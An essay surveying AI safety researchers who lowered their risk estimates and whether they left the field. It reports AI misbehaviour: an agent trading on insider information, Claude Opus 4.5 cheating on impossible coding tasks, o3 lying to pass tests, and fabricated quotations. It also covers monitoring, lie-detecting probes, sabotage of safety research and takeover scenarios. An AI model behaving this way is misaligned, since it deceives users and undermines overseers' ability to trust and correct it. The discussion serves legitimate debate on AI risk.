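# People who left AI safety work after coming to see AI risk as lower

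## What counts as leaving AI safety over a lower estimate of risk

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Most people who enter the field think the danger is serious. Some later came to see it as smaller, and some of them went to build AI systems, moved to other causes or became less involved. These departures are hard to find and even harder to explain, because people change jobs for many reasons and rarely publish their reasons. They matter to anyone who treats AI safety workers' opinions as evidence of how dangerous AI is.

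### The field and its backers

AI safety work is paid or sustained unpaid work intended to lower the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. It includes research, such as trying to work out what a neural network is computing or testing a new model for dangerous abilities. It also includes policy work and field-building, which means finding, training and funding people to do the research and policy work. Capabilities work mainly aims to make AI systems more able or more widely useful.

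Whether work counts as AI safety has to depend on its main aim, since one technique can serve both safety and product development. Paul Christiano used to lead alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, at the AI company OpenAI. While there, he helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). The method came out of safety research, and it also made chatbots far more useful as products.

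An employer's name is also a poor guide to whether someone has left AI safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 40 full-time equivalents in technical safety research at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, so a researcher who joins one of these companies may not have left the field. The same analysis puts the whole field at roughly 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Its author guessed at headcounts from team pages, LinkedIn and published output. One reader noticed that successive revisions raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the current total might be 50 to 100% too low. Even exact totals would not show how many people left, because a field could grow from 400 people to 1,100 with no departures or with 300 departures and 1,000 arrivals.

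Many of these workers, and much of their funding, come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest whose figures are often best guesses, lists Coefficient Giving as by far the biggest funder, with about $400 million for AI safety in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Small grants also matter. EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total. In 2026 EA Funds announced the fund's closure and opened a successor devoted mainly to AI safety and governance.

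Effective altruism also has ties to the AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed on the stock market. Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026. *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) complains that the listing enriched staff who are effective altruists or sympathetic to the movement, and *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that the movement has grown too close to the companies. These ties matter for studying departures because safety researchers, their funders and some staff of the companies whose products worry them come from the same circle of people, and a person can move between these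 roles without leaving it.

### What a risk estimate refers to

A risk estimate, or p(doom) in the field's slang, is the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe. The number means little unless the person specifies the type of catastrophe and the time frame.

Field reports that Christiano spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano meant by takeover that AI systems would pursue goals and run affairs on Earth as humans do now, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen against the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process, but the definition doesn't require deaths. A few days later, in an interview published as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk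 for the coming year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers pressed ahead without precautions that slowed them down.

So one speaker, within about a week, gave an estimate for three years, another for one year, and a third that applied only if developers took no costly precautions. The differences between these estimates don't show that the speaker changed their mind. The same caution applies to people whose estimates seem to have dropped. Someone who used to expect superhuman AI by 2030 and now expects it in 2045 will give a much lower estimate of risk for the next five years, but may give the same one as before for the century.

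### Three conditions for a belief-driven departure

A leaver is someone who did AI safety work and has stopped or sharply reduced it, for any reason. A stayer still does safety work, even if their estimate of AI risk has fallen. A leaver's departure is belief-driven if a fall in their own risk estimate helped cause it.

Requiring past safety work excludes the many computer scientists who never took AI risk seriously and never worked on it. It also excludes people who planned a career in safety but lost interest before they began. This second group should be listed separately, because a survey of the current field will miss them too. Some cases are hard to classify. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists the forecasting group Epoch AI among safety organisations, but observers disagree about whether the former Epoch AI staff who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work,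 had previously been doing safety work.

A person's estimate counts as lower only if it has fallen from their own earlier estimate for the same outcome over the same span of time. Some people enter the field with an estimate of about 1%, because they think a small chance of an enormous loss is worth devoting a career to. If one of them leaves with the same estimate, they left for some other reason. People can also leave because their estimate has risen, and they now believe that disaster is coming and that their work will not prevent it. Such departures are driven by beliefs about risk, but they do not count here.

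Cause is the hardest of the three to establish. The test is whether the person would have changed work when they did if their estimate had not fallen. A partial cause is enough. For example, a researcher meets the condition if their estimate halves and they then accept a better-paid job they would have refused a year earlier. If someone's estimate falls only after they join an AI company, the new job may have changed their belief. Outsiders can rarely tell which caused which, so the evidence is usually the person's own account, and people's accounts of their own motives can be unreliable.

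Published changes of mind often don't fully establish that someone left AI safety because they came to see the risk as lower. A commenter on *My AI vibes are shifting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked why the considerations it listed should lower p(doom) from 5% to 1%. That drop alone does not establish that anyone left a job.

### Where leavers go

People who leave AI safety draw the most attention when they move to capabilities work, but that move requires more than a low estimate of risk. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely might still see no reason to speed up AI. To help build it, they must also think that faster progress does good, or at least that their own contribution does no harm, or that the pay and interest of the work outweigh the harm.

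Moving to another cause, such as global health, animal welfare or pandemic preparedness, takes only a change in how a person ranks causes. Many effective altruists already rank some of these causes close to AI safety. Pedersen and Moss, in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, analysed about 1,850 responses and found AI risks tied with global health and poverty as the top-rated cause. Around 70% of respondents called each of them a top or near-top priority; 35% put AI risks in the top category and 30% put global health there. Highly engaged members rated AI risks higher than less engaged members did. The survey covered the wider movement, not just people who work on AI safety, so it shows the views of the community around many safety workers but not how many of those workers would switch causes.

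Reduced involvement covers everyone who drops to a few hours a month, takes an ordinary job, or goes back to university to study something else. It is probably the least visible destination. Starting a company or charity leaves public traces, such as announcements or the appointment of a director, but a person who gradually stops attending meetings and applying for grants leaves almost nothing for a later researcher to find. Any list compiled from public statements will therefore overrepresent founders and bloggers.

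Moving from one kind of safety work to another, such as from laboratory research to AI policy, does not count as a departure under any of these headings.

### Why a lower estimate need not lead to leaving

Suppose the value of a year of safety work is proportional to a researcher's estimate of AI risk, and a year is worth 100 units when the estimate is 20%. If the estimate falls to 2%, a year is worth 10 units. Whether the researcher should leave then depends on the best alternative. An alternative worth 30 units a year is better than safety work if the estimate is below 6%, while one worth 5 units is better only if the estimate is below 1%.

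| Risk estimate | Value of a year of safety work | If the alternative is worth 5 | If the alternative is worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | stay | stay |
| 6% | 30 | stay | no difference |
| 2% | 10 | stay | leave |
| 1% | 5 | no difference | leave |

Two researchers can lower their estimates of AI risk by the same amount, for the same reasons, and reasonably make opposite decisions about whether to leave AI safety work.

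The value of a year of safety work is proportional to the estimate of risk only if the share of the danger that the year removes stays the same. If the estimate falls tenfold because the problem now looks likely to solve itself, an extra researcher may remove a smaller share than before, and the value of staying would then fall by more than a factor of ten. If it falls tenfold because a problem that looked hopeless now looks tractable, each researcher may remove a larger share. If that share rises tenfold, the year is worth as much as before.

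Safety workers argue about this among themselves. *You’re allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a safety researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default, without special effort. Colleagues kept asking whether he was really more than 99% sure, and whether he shouldn't keep working on the last 1%. The essay grants that 1% of something huge is still huge, but replies that people should notice when their top priority has become "arguably 100x less important", and that their friends should let them step back. The factor of 100 holds only for someone who began nearly certain of disaster. For someone who began at 20%, a drop to 1% is twentyfold, and the colleagues could fairly say that this leaves plenty to work for. The argument for letting friends step back is stronger, because a community that answers every lowered estimate by pointing to the remaining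 1% will find it hard to learn that estimates are falling.

A commenter objected that alignment by default is a minority opinion and that nobody knows how hard the problem is. The author largely agreed, and distinguished a person's hunch from the view they should hold after taking other people's opinions into account. Someone may have a hunch that the risk is 1%, estimate it at 10% after considering what others think, and act on the 10%. Anyone who records that person's p(doom) needs to know which number they were given.

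### A fall for one outcome and not another

Someone's estimate of risk can also fall for one kind of catastrophe and stay the same for others. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Most of them used "existential catastrophe" as the philosopher Toby Ord does, to mean the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which requires neither extinction nor a sudden coup. The most common scenario was a takeover by an AI system whose goals differ from its operator's and which may hide the difference to avoid correction. Seven of the experts accepted this scenario to some degree and two explicitly disagreed with it. McLean warns that the other eight did not necessarily have a view on it, because not every subject came up in every interview. Some respondents worried more about instability, extreme inequality, the collapse of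 institutions, or a gradual loss of human influence as AI systems take over more of society's functions. One of them, the researcher David Krueger, attributed the danger to the world's failure to coordinate, which he compared with the slow response to climate change.

Reassuring evidence about how AI models behave bears on the risk of a violent takeover but hardly at all on the gradual loss of control that Krueger describes. A researcher might put the chance of a violent takeover at 10% and the chance of a gradual loss of control at another 10%, with no overlap between the two. If reassuring experiments persuade her to cut the first figure to 1%, her total falls only from 20% to 11%. She might sensibly leave technical alignment to work on how governments and companies use AI, and she would still count as having stayed in AI safety. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* recommends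 a similar shift, towards the security of AI systems and the question of how society should use them responsibly. Her answers to a questionnaire would show a dramatic change of mind if it covered only violent takeover, but a modest one if it covered only catastrophe in general.

### What a survey of the present field leaves out

A survey of people who now work in AI safety omits those who have left. If those who left give lower estimates of risk than those who stayed, the survey's average will be higher than the average among everyone who has done the work. The size of the difference depends on how many left and how far apart the two groups' estimates are. Selection at entry can also raise the average, and McLean lists it among the limitations of the interviews, since everyone approached already accepted, at least in part, that AI poses an existential risk.

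## Individual accounts: who lowered their estimate, who left and who stayed

To find people who left AI safety because they came to see less danger, one has to read what they themselves wrote or said. Most of this material is on the Effective Altruism Forum, on LessWrong (a discussion site where much of the field argues in public), on personal sites and in podcast interviews. Comment threads are useful because people often mention a changed estimate while arguing about something else. One LessWrong commenter noticed that their p(doom) was dropping, mostly for the next decade or two, but a remark like that gives no information about the person's work.

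Changes of belief and changes of job are rarely recorded in the same document. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, the alignment researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso explained why he had stopped worrying about the classic alignment problem, but did not mention resigning. A news article, Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, reports his resignation. A page from his former employer, the safety organisation FAR.AI, titled *Adrià Garriga-Alonso*, describes his work there in the past tense, but still under the heading "Member of Technical Staff". Someone who read only the essay would have counted him among those who changed their minds and stayed.

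This kind of search is more likely to find people who like to write, which skews both the head count and the reasons given. Forum readers reward detailed arguments, so technical reasons are overrepresented, while someone whose worry simply faded has little to post.

### Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit

Garriga-Alonso did a doctorate at Cambridge and worked at Redwood Research on interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network computes. At FAR.AI he studied the goals of "learned optimizers", networks that have learned through training to pursue goals of their own. He says he quit his safety job in December 2025 because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

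He called himself "fairly convinced", and increasingly so, that AI systems were coming to do what their developers intend, and wrote elsewhere that alignment had proved much easier than expected. These statements show that he lowered his estimate of the risk, but he gave no probability for before or after, so the size of the change is unknown.

Much of his evidence came from experiments that other people read as warnings. In one, by Apollo Research, a trading agent built on ChatGPT hears of an unannounced merger while a manager stresses how much the firm depends on the agent, and it buys the shares. Garriga-Alonso thinks it guessed correctly what the manager wanted. He cites a finding that misconduct fell to nearly 0% when the system prompt strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when the prompt strongly encouraged it. So the models obey clear instructions, at least in that setting,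 but this is less reassuring where nobody foresaw the misconduct and so nobody forbade it.

He also pointed to work by Cundy and Gleave, who trained a probe to detect lying from a model's internal activity and then rewarded the model for passing the probe. Lies fell from 25% to 5%, and the model did not learn to fool the probe even though the probe stayed fixed. His most direct argument was that models were not yet clever enough to hide a plot in the reasoning they write out before they answer, and that nobody had seen them plot there to take over the world.

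Readers disputed this. One complained from experience of invented quotations and disabled tests, and posted a session in which ChatGPT made up passages from a scanned PDF. Garriga-Alonso tried the same file, and the model gave him a quotation even though it couldn't read the scan. He conceded "a bit of an update", though he called the problem hallucination. Another reader cited Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, which cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time under a prompt that asked it to report such tasks instead. That figure weakens Garriga-Alonso's reading of the trading experiment, because the user in these tasks had stated plainly what they wanted. He later added to a footnote on insider trading that it was "naive, perhaps like the rest of the post". The copy he posted on Substack as agarriga lacks the addition.

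He argued for leaving both because he thought the risk was lower and because he thought an extra researcher would now remove very little of the remaining danger. Replying to an alignment researcher at Anthropic, he said alignment was on track partly because people there were doing it well. He said they should carry on and the rest of the field should find something else to do, though the situation would be terrible if everyone quit at once.

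He proposed turning to causes including factory farming, the welfare of digital minds, bioterrorism, preventing a permanent dictatorship, and the gradual loss of human influence to AI-driven markets. Work on the last two could count as AI safety, so if he took up either, he left technical alignment but stayed in the wider field. Otherwise, his is the clearest belief-driven departure among these accounts, because he gives the belief itself as his reason for quitting.

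### A safety career dropped before it began

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, trained in mathematics and computer science, considered working on AI safety but gave up the idea after attributing the belief in AI risk to three biases. This person never did safety work, so they belong on a separate list from the people who left it.

One bias came from language. People hear "self-driving car" and imagine a driver with good intentions, whereas "pre-driven car" would remind them that a manufacturer coded rules which fail clumsily in unforeseen conditions. The author tried rewriting arguments for AI risk without words that give software agency, and found that none stayed convincing. The exercise is a good check on sloppy thinking, but things without intentions can still be dangerous, as when a bridge collapses. The central worry can also be stated without such words: a fitted model that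 picks whichever actions score highest on some measure may pick actions its makers would have forbidden. When Opus 4.5 cheats on a programming task, the program is faulty even if the model is described as a text-predicting function. The comparison to hand-coded rules also suits language models badly, since nobody writes down the rules they follow.

Another bias was the wish to matter. The author already had well-paid, respected and enjoyable skills, and lacked only the cosmic significance that a career in preventing extinction offers. Someone who discovers this bias has reason to distrust their earlier confidence, but the bias is not evidence about AI, so they should weigh the arguments again rather than assume they fail. Garriga-Alonso made a related point about salaries, warning that people have an incentive to exaggerate the problem they work on.

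The third bias was anchoring, the tendency to rely on whatever numbers come to mind first. Advocates write the number of possible future lives with exponents, but write probabilities as percentages with a few digits. Because 0.0000001% looks absurd, people settle on a probability that is too high, multiply it by an astronomical number of lives, and get an enormous value for safety work. This argument has some merit. A reader of a different forum thread suspected that people say 5% when they mean that they can't rule it out, and noticed that hardly anyone says 0.1%.

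The author instead put the chance that AI safety work is effective below 10^-50, and defended that figure in what the author called a very rough draft. Getting there from even odds takes evidence as strong as 166 coin tosses in a row landing heads. If the risk is instead 1%, and a field of 1,000 people can remove a hundredth of it, with each contributing equally, then one career has a one in ten million chance of averting catastrophe. That is small, but 43 orders of magnitude larger than 10^-50. One reader replied that the value of the work does not depend on astronomical numbers of future lives. This reader rejected the argument from future lives altogether and still ranked AI safety projects among the top priorities, because most moral views count extinction as bad.

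### David Dalrymple, whose estimate fell furthest

David Dalrymple, known as davidad, ran Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its engineers would keep powerful AI in a container, like uranium, and take out only products that came with a proof that they met their specification.

Transformer reported that in January 2026 he cut his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment. By July, his estimate was below 5%, according to *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The interview's introduction gives a 2022 estimate of seventy-something percent, but an AI model wrote that introduction, so 40–50% is the safer starting point.

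Dalrymple's views have reversed twice. He read the futurist Ray Kurzweil at eight, in 1999, and grew up expecting superhuman machines to be wise. After AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without studying any human games and beat the version that had learned from people, he concluded that a machine could become dangerously capable without picking up any human values. In 2025 he changed his mind again, after conversations about moral philosophy with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. In *Dialogue* (2026), a written debate with Gabriel Alfour, he argues that an AI can in principle be capable without being moral, but that in practice the most efficient way to build capability involves learning nearly all human concepts, including what it means to be good.

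Dalrymple points to research on emergent misalignment to explain the mechanism. Researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure code, and it went on to praise Hitler when someone asked about politics. Dalrymple infers that models represent good and evil along a single internal direction, so training on one virtue strengthens the others. By the same reasoning, training on one vice can strengthen other vices. He calls OpenAI's o3 a pathological liar and blames training that rewarded it for passing tests by any means.

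Alfour replied that neither people nor language models have discovered any general concept of goodness, and that models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt. He also argued that long conversations with a model retrain a person's sense of what is right, and he had expected Dalrymple's confidence to return in this way. Dalrymple agreed that models still often deceived their users in 2026. He describes his evidence as too empirical to transfer to anyone else, so outsiders have his testimony and little they can check.

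Other people have described Dalrymple's change of view more strongly than he does. Vendrov wrote in *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform* that Dalrymple had "updated strongly away from believing in AI x-risk". But Transformer observed that a 5% chance of extinction would still exceed some estimates for nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics combined. According to the podcast's notes, Dalrymple is also certain that biological humans will gradually lose their influence, though he does not think this is necessarily bad. Someone who accepted that forecast and considered the outcome a catastrophe would have to put the risk near 100%.

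Dalrymple left ARIA in the spring of 2026 to start his own project on training AI systems to be wise, and Nora Ammann now leads the programme. He changed his approach partly because he had lowered his estimate of the risk, but also because he no longer believed that governments would coordinate a slowdown, which his earlier plan depended on. He counts as having stayed in the field because his work still aims at a safe outcome from advanced AI.

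### Pope and Belrose on training and evolution

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose are sometimes mentioned as people who turned optimistic, but their estimates were already low in their best-known statements. In a 2023 reply to the field's best-known pessimist and one of its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Pope called himself an "alignment insider" and put the chance of doom at around 5%. Belrose, then head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, put existential risk from a technical failure of alignment at 1–2%. Her figure excludes deliberate misuse and political catastrophe, which she took seriously. She thought an enforced worldwide pause on AI, if it worked, would carry a 30–40% chance of tyranny. Both were doing alignment or interpretability research when they made these statements.

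They are responding to an analogy of Yudkowsky's. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, yet humans invented contraception and crave ice cream. Developers who select an AI for good behaviour might likewise end up with a system that has a different goal and pursues it once conditions change.

Pope replied that evolution could not shape human values directly. It could only select genomes, which specify a learning process and some crude rewards, from which each brain then learns its own values. Ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not select for caring about it, and it could not select against a taste for ice cream before ice cream existed. Developers, by contrast, adjust the neural network itself. At each training step they measure the error in its output and change every parameter slightly to reduce that error. They also choose the examples,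 can add new ones when they see a bad habit forming, and start with a model that has already learned human concepts from human text. Belrose calls that text "dripping with human values", and expects behaviour learned in training to carry over to new situations, much as human learning does.

So the analogy with evolution is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky wanted. But Pope's advice on ice cream, which came down to not rewarding an AI for bad actions, drew the obvious objection that developers may not recognise a bad action. Suppose people train a model by pressing a thumbs-up button whenever its answer satisfies them. In training, "the person was satisfied" and "someone pressed the button" always occur together, so either goal would earn full reward. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when the model finds a way to get the button pressed without satisfying anyone. Exact control over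 the parameters does not help, because the update formula lowers an error that has been measured incorrectly.

Other critics questioned what level of AI capability Pope and Belrose had in mind. One alignment researcher shared their optimism about models not much smarter than people, but doubted that it extended to models far beyond human level, whose work people could no longer judge. Belrose and Pope's answer was that they expected each generation of controllable AI to help control the next.

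That works if each generation really shares its overseers' goals. Another commenter described a weaker kind of control, in which monitoring prevents an AI from doing damage while people get useful work from it. Such an AI could be waiting for a task that nobody can check, and a chain of supervisors built on it would fail at that point. The same commenter put the risk of catastrophe on the default path at about 15% even for AI with exactly human abilities, because companies would run so many copies so fast. The bootstrapping argument is therefore a reason for hope, but it does not justify an estimate as low as 1% without evidence that every generation really shares its overseers' goals.

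One defender of the optimists reported in the same discussion that their estimate had fallen from about 10% to below 5%. About a year later, this person was slightly more hopeful about the technical problem but gave an overall figure nearer 20%. The new figure included lasting totalitarianism and other political disasters, which the earlier one had probably left out, so the two are probably not directly comparable.

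### Four optimists interviewed around 2019

Some people working on safety have had low estimates for years. Around 2019, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, interviewed four researchers who thought developers would probably solve the safety problem in the ordinary course of their work. Rohin Shah was one of them and summarised all four interviews.

Shah gave about a 90% chance that AI would cause no existential catastrophe even without extra effort from longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future. He expected problems to show up early and developers to fix them, since nobody wants an AI that works against its owner. The estimate depended on gradual progress. If AI advanced in a sudden jump, he put the chance of catastrophe at 70%, though he stressed how unsure he was of that figure. These estimates imply that he thought such a jump less than about 15% likely,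 since a higher likelihood would push the overall risk above 10%.

Paul Christiano estimated that AI reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort could halve the loss. He reasoned partly that only a few things can each reduce the future's value by 10%, because otherwise nothing would be left. Readers objected that losses compound, so ten independent dangers of that size would still leave 0.9^10, or about 35%, of the original value. The objection weakens this reason for starting from a low number, but he had others, such as the many separate points at which a path to disaster could fail.

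Adam Gleave put about a 10% chance on the problem being as hard as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, believed. He still saw useful work to do, because the field was not doing the engineering needed for safe and reliable systems. The economist Robin Hanson expected human-level AI to take centuries and thought that perhaps a hundred people should monitor the issue. Shah agreed with almost all of Hanson's case, though he noticed that it was more or less an argument against his own research.

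None of this means that anyone's estimate fell, and it did not lead Gleave to leave. In December 2025, the month Garriga-Alonso says he quit, Gleave opened FAR.AI's alignment workshop in San Diego. In that speech, the basis for *AI in 2025*, he told an audience of more than 300 that this was one of the most important times to be working on alignment. He and Garriga-Alonso had worked at the same organisation and both doubted the traditional arguments for doom, but they drew opposite conclusions about what to do.

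### Sempere, Bensinger and who bothers to argue

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) put the chance of doom at around 10% and called estimates of 70 or 80% within our lifetimes probably just incorrect. He was arguing partly against his own past views, which he had absorbed between 2016 and 2019 around MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran reasoning workshops. He did not report leaving a safety job, but he became more interested in dangers other than AI and in general protection such as bunkers.

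He doubted some long arguments built from vague concepts. If disaster requires five steps and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of disaster is only about 33%. Proponents answer that AI could go wrong by many routes, each of which would add to the total chance. Many early arguments also described imagined machines quite unlike today's neural networks. He distrusted the social setting too, because he thought workshops and a rationality camp had separated young people from their normal lives and made them easier to persuade.

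Sempere's most interesting objection applies directly to people who leave. He wrote that a small, clever community had spent years producing arguments for AI risk, and that no community had put the same effort into arguments against it. He quoted a fellow forecaster's explanation that people who hear the case and think it nonsense will go and do something else rather than spend years as dissidents. The sceptics' best arguments therefore never get written, and a fair-minded newcomer finds the believers' case stronger.

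Rob Bensinger, who worked on research communications at MIRI, thought this effect was real but minor. He said that machine-learning researchers far outnumber people who worry about AI risk, and have money and reputation at stake in arguing that their work is safe. MIRI began as a project to speed up AI, and coming to fear AI lost it, among other things, the support of its first big donor, Peter Thiel. He also thought the debate had gone on long enough for anyone to look up the main arguments on both sides, and that an imbalance in effort matters much less after a thousand arguments than after ten.

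Bensinger makes a good case against the idea that money produced MIRI's pessimism, but he conceded more than he seems to have intended about the missing arguments against AI risk. He thought people might have put more effort into arguing against AI risk than for it, but that this effort was shallower, the kind that goes into a newspaper column or an argument at the office. Sempere had said that full-time work on the case against AI risk was missing, and former safety researchers are among the few who could do it. Garriga-Alonso did some of this work, and readers rebutted it in the same thread. He had already left to do something else, and it is unknown whether a second or third version would have held up better.

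Social pressure can also lead people to give moderate estimates. Bensinger suspected that by 2023 effective altruists had an incentive to name a middling probability, high enough to seem serious but low enough to seem sane. A staff member at 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, replied to Sempere that they had reached about 5% by starting from the arguments of the most worried experts, which they found persuasive, and then lowering their estimate to allow for the kinds of bias Sempere described. An estimate made this way can fall because the evidence improved or because the person trusts the experts less.

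An estimate of AI risk can rise the same way. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here’s why* attributes most of the increase in its estimate to dropping a discount that had cut the figure by more than a factor of ten.

### What divides leavers from stayers

| Person | Safety role at the time | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adrià Garriga-Alonso | Researcher, FAR.AI | No figure | No figure; expects current methods to suffice | Quit in December 2025; proposed other causes |
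| Forum writer on three biases | None; had considered one | No figure | Below 10^-50 that safety work is effective | Dropped the plan |
| David Dalrymple | Programme director, ARIA | 40–50%, extinction | Below 5% | New alignment project |
| Quintin Pope | Alignment researcher | No figure | About 5%, doom | No departure stated |
| Nora Belrose | Head of interpretability, EleutherAI | No figure | 1–2%, technical alignment failure | No departure stated |
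| Rohin Shah | Safety researcher | No figure | About 10%, without extra longtermist effort | Continued research at the time |
| Adam Gleave | Safety researcher | No figure | About 10% that the problem is as hard as MIRI thinks | At FAR.AI in December 2025 |
| Nuño Sempere | None stated; forecaster | No figure | About 10%, doom | More interest in other risks |

Only Dalrymple gave figures for his risk estimate both before and after he changed his mind, and he stayed in safety work. Pope, Belrose, Shah and Gleave were all doing safety work when they gave their low estimates, so a low estimate is not a reliable sign that someone has left.

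Leavers and stayers mostly agree about present-day models. The Anthropic researcher who debated Garriga-Alonso agreed that current systems were quite well aligned and gave each of the main routes to catastrophe less than even odds. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says developers can improve their safeguards step by step, but also that they are still working "on easy mode" because the models are not yet superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has found that using AI to supervise AI works better than he expected, but he still thinks much of it would fail with models far beyond human ability. He believes the risk responds strongly to effort and could fall to 7% with political will and heavy investment. That belief is a reason to stay in the field, one that Garriga-Alonso lacked because he thought existing effort was sufficient.

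They disagree about whether supervision will stay as easy as it has been. Garriga-Alonso reasoned by induction that an aligned model can help align a slightly smarter successor, which can then help align the next. The Anthropic researcher feared that a model with bad goals could secretly sabotage safety research and pass those goals to its successor, without needing the power to seize control itself. The researcher also argued that AI improves exponentially, so the gap between each new model and the one that has to check it keeps growing.

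Another commenter questioned the units used to compare models. If the length of task a model can finish doubles at regular intervals, the gap between successive models grows in hours but stays constant in doublings. Suppose the new model completes a two-hour task half the time. If the task is split into two one-hour parts, the old model completes each part half the time and both a quarter of the time. The same relation holds between each later model and its predecessor. Similarly, in computer chess, hardware improved 100- to 1,000-fold per decade while ratings rose by a steady 400 points or so.

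The Anthropic researcher answered that some tasks cannot be split, and that overseeing a system smarter than oneself may be one of them. I think a decision to leave should depend on whether oversight can be split, which would be easy to test on a small scale. Researchers could plant errors in a newer model's work, have an older model check it, and see whether the share of errors caught stays constant from one generation to the next.

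### How the reasons have fared

Models have kept improving in modest steps, which supports Shah's expectation of gradual progress and the hope of learning from mistakes. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026) reports that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, though the gains have not kept up with the rising stakes. But there is now less time to learn, and *Have we already lost?* (2026) no longer rules out nearly complete automation of coding by 2028. Hanson's forecast has held up worst, since he compared the current boom with earlier ones that came to little, and AI has now begun to speed up its own development.

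The evidence that developers will fix what goes wrong is mixed. Dalrymple thinks companies learned from o3, because a dishonest product does not sell. But he also judges that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were steps in the wrong direction before Fable 5 recovered. *Have we already lost?* reports that Anthropic loosened its safety policy and that many companies' policies never mention withdrawing a deployed model. It still answers no to the question in its title, in a later part on reasons for optimism.

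Two of the people interviewed around 2019 said what would make them more worried. Gleave named an arms race and solid evidence for speculative fears about AI systems having hidden goals. The race is now under way. Dalrymple expects about five competitors to stay close together, and welcomes this because AI systems from different makers can check one another. Christiano named a non-catastrophic treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it detects a chance to misbehave. Researchers have since elicited blackmail, deception and cheating from models, but mostly in tests designed for that purpose, so this is weaker evidence than a spontaneous case in ordinary use would be.

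Christiano's estimate appears to have risen. In December 2022 he put the total risk at 10–20%. Field reported that Christiano, speaking at the Hinton Lectures in November 2026, called the risk of a takeover within three years high. The comparison is rough because a takeover might not destroy all the value of the future.

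## The founders of Mechanize and the dispute over Epoch AI

In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI, a research group that tracks and forecasts progress in AI, and founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all human work. Some effective altruists saw them as safety researchers who had changed sides. Whether that is accurate depends on Epoch's purpose and on what the three believed while they worked there.

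### What Epoch was set up to do

Epoch designs benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI models can do, and studies trends in AI. Jaime Sevilla, its director, wrote in April 2025 that he had co-founded it to get more evidence on AI and on AI risk. Gathering such evidence can count as safety work, since anyone planning precautions needs to know how fast AI is advancing, but it also helps people who want AI to advance faster. Sevilla says he tries to make the work useful whatever the reader believes. He pointed out that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read forecasts of very rapid progress, rely heavily on Epoch's work, although he disagrees with both.

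Much of the later anger was about money. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, funded Epoch. In early 2023 Epoch also asked on the Effective Altruism Forum for enough money to last until September 2025, and it was still recruiting there in December 2024. A commenter who reread those posts found that they didn't specifically mention the AI safety community, but thought readers could reasonably have assumed that Epoch shared that community's aims.

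### From Epoch to Mechanize to Google

The founders announced that they would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to "enable the full automation of the economy". Barnett described the company as a bet that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary jobs across the economy rather than from "geniuses in a data center", meaning large numbers of superhuman AI researchers.

They began with software because a program can grade the results. Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, describes each training environment as a prompt, a working codebase and a grader. An AI agent changes the code in response to the prompt, for example to add a feature, and the grader checks whether the change does what was requested. Training then reinforces behaviour that passes. In May 2026 the company published a much longer test, in which an agent has 24 hours to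 write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch, according to 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026).

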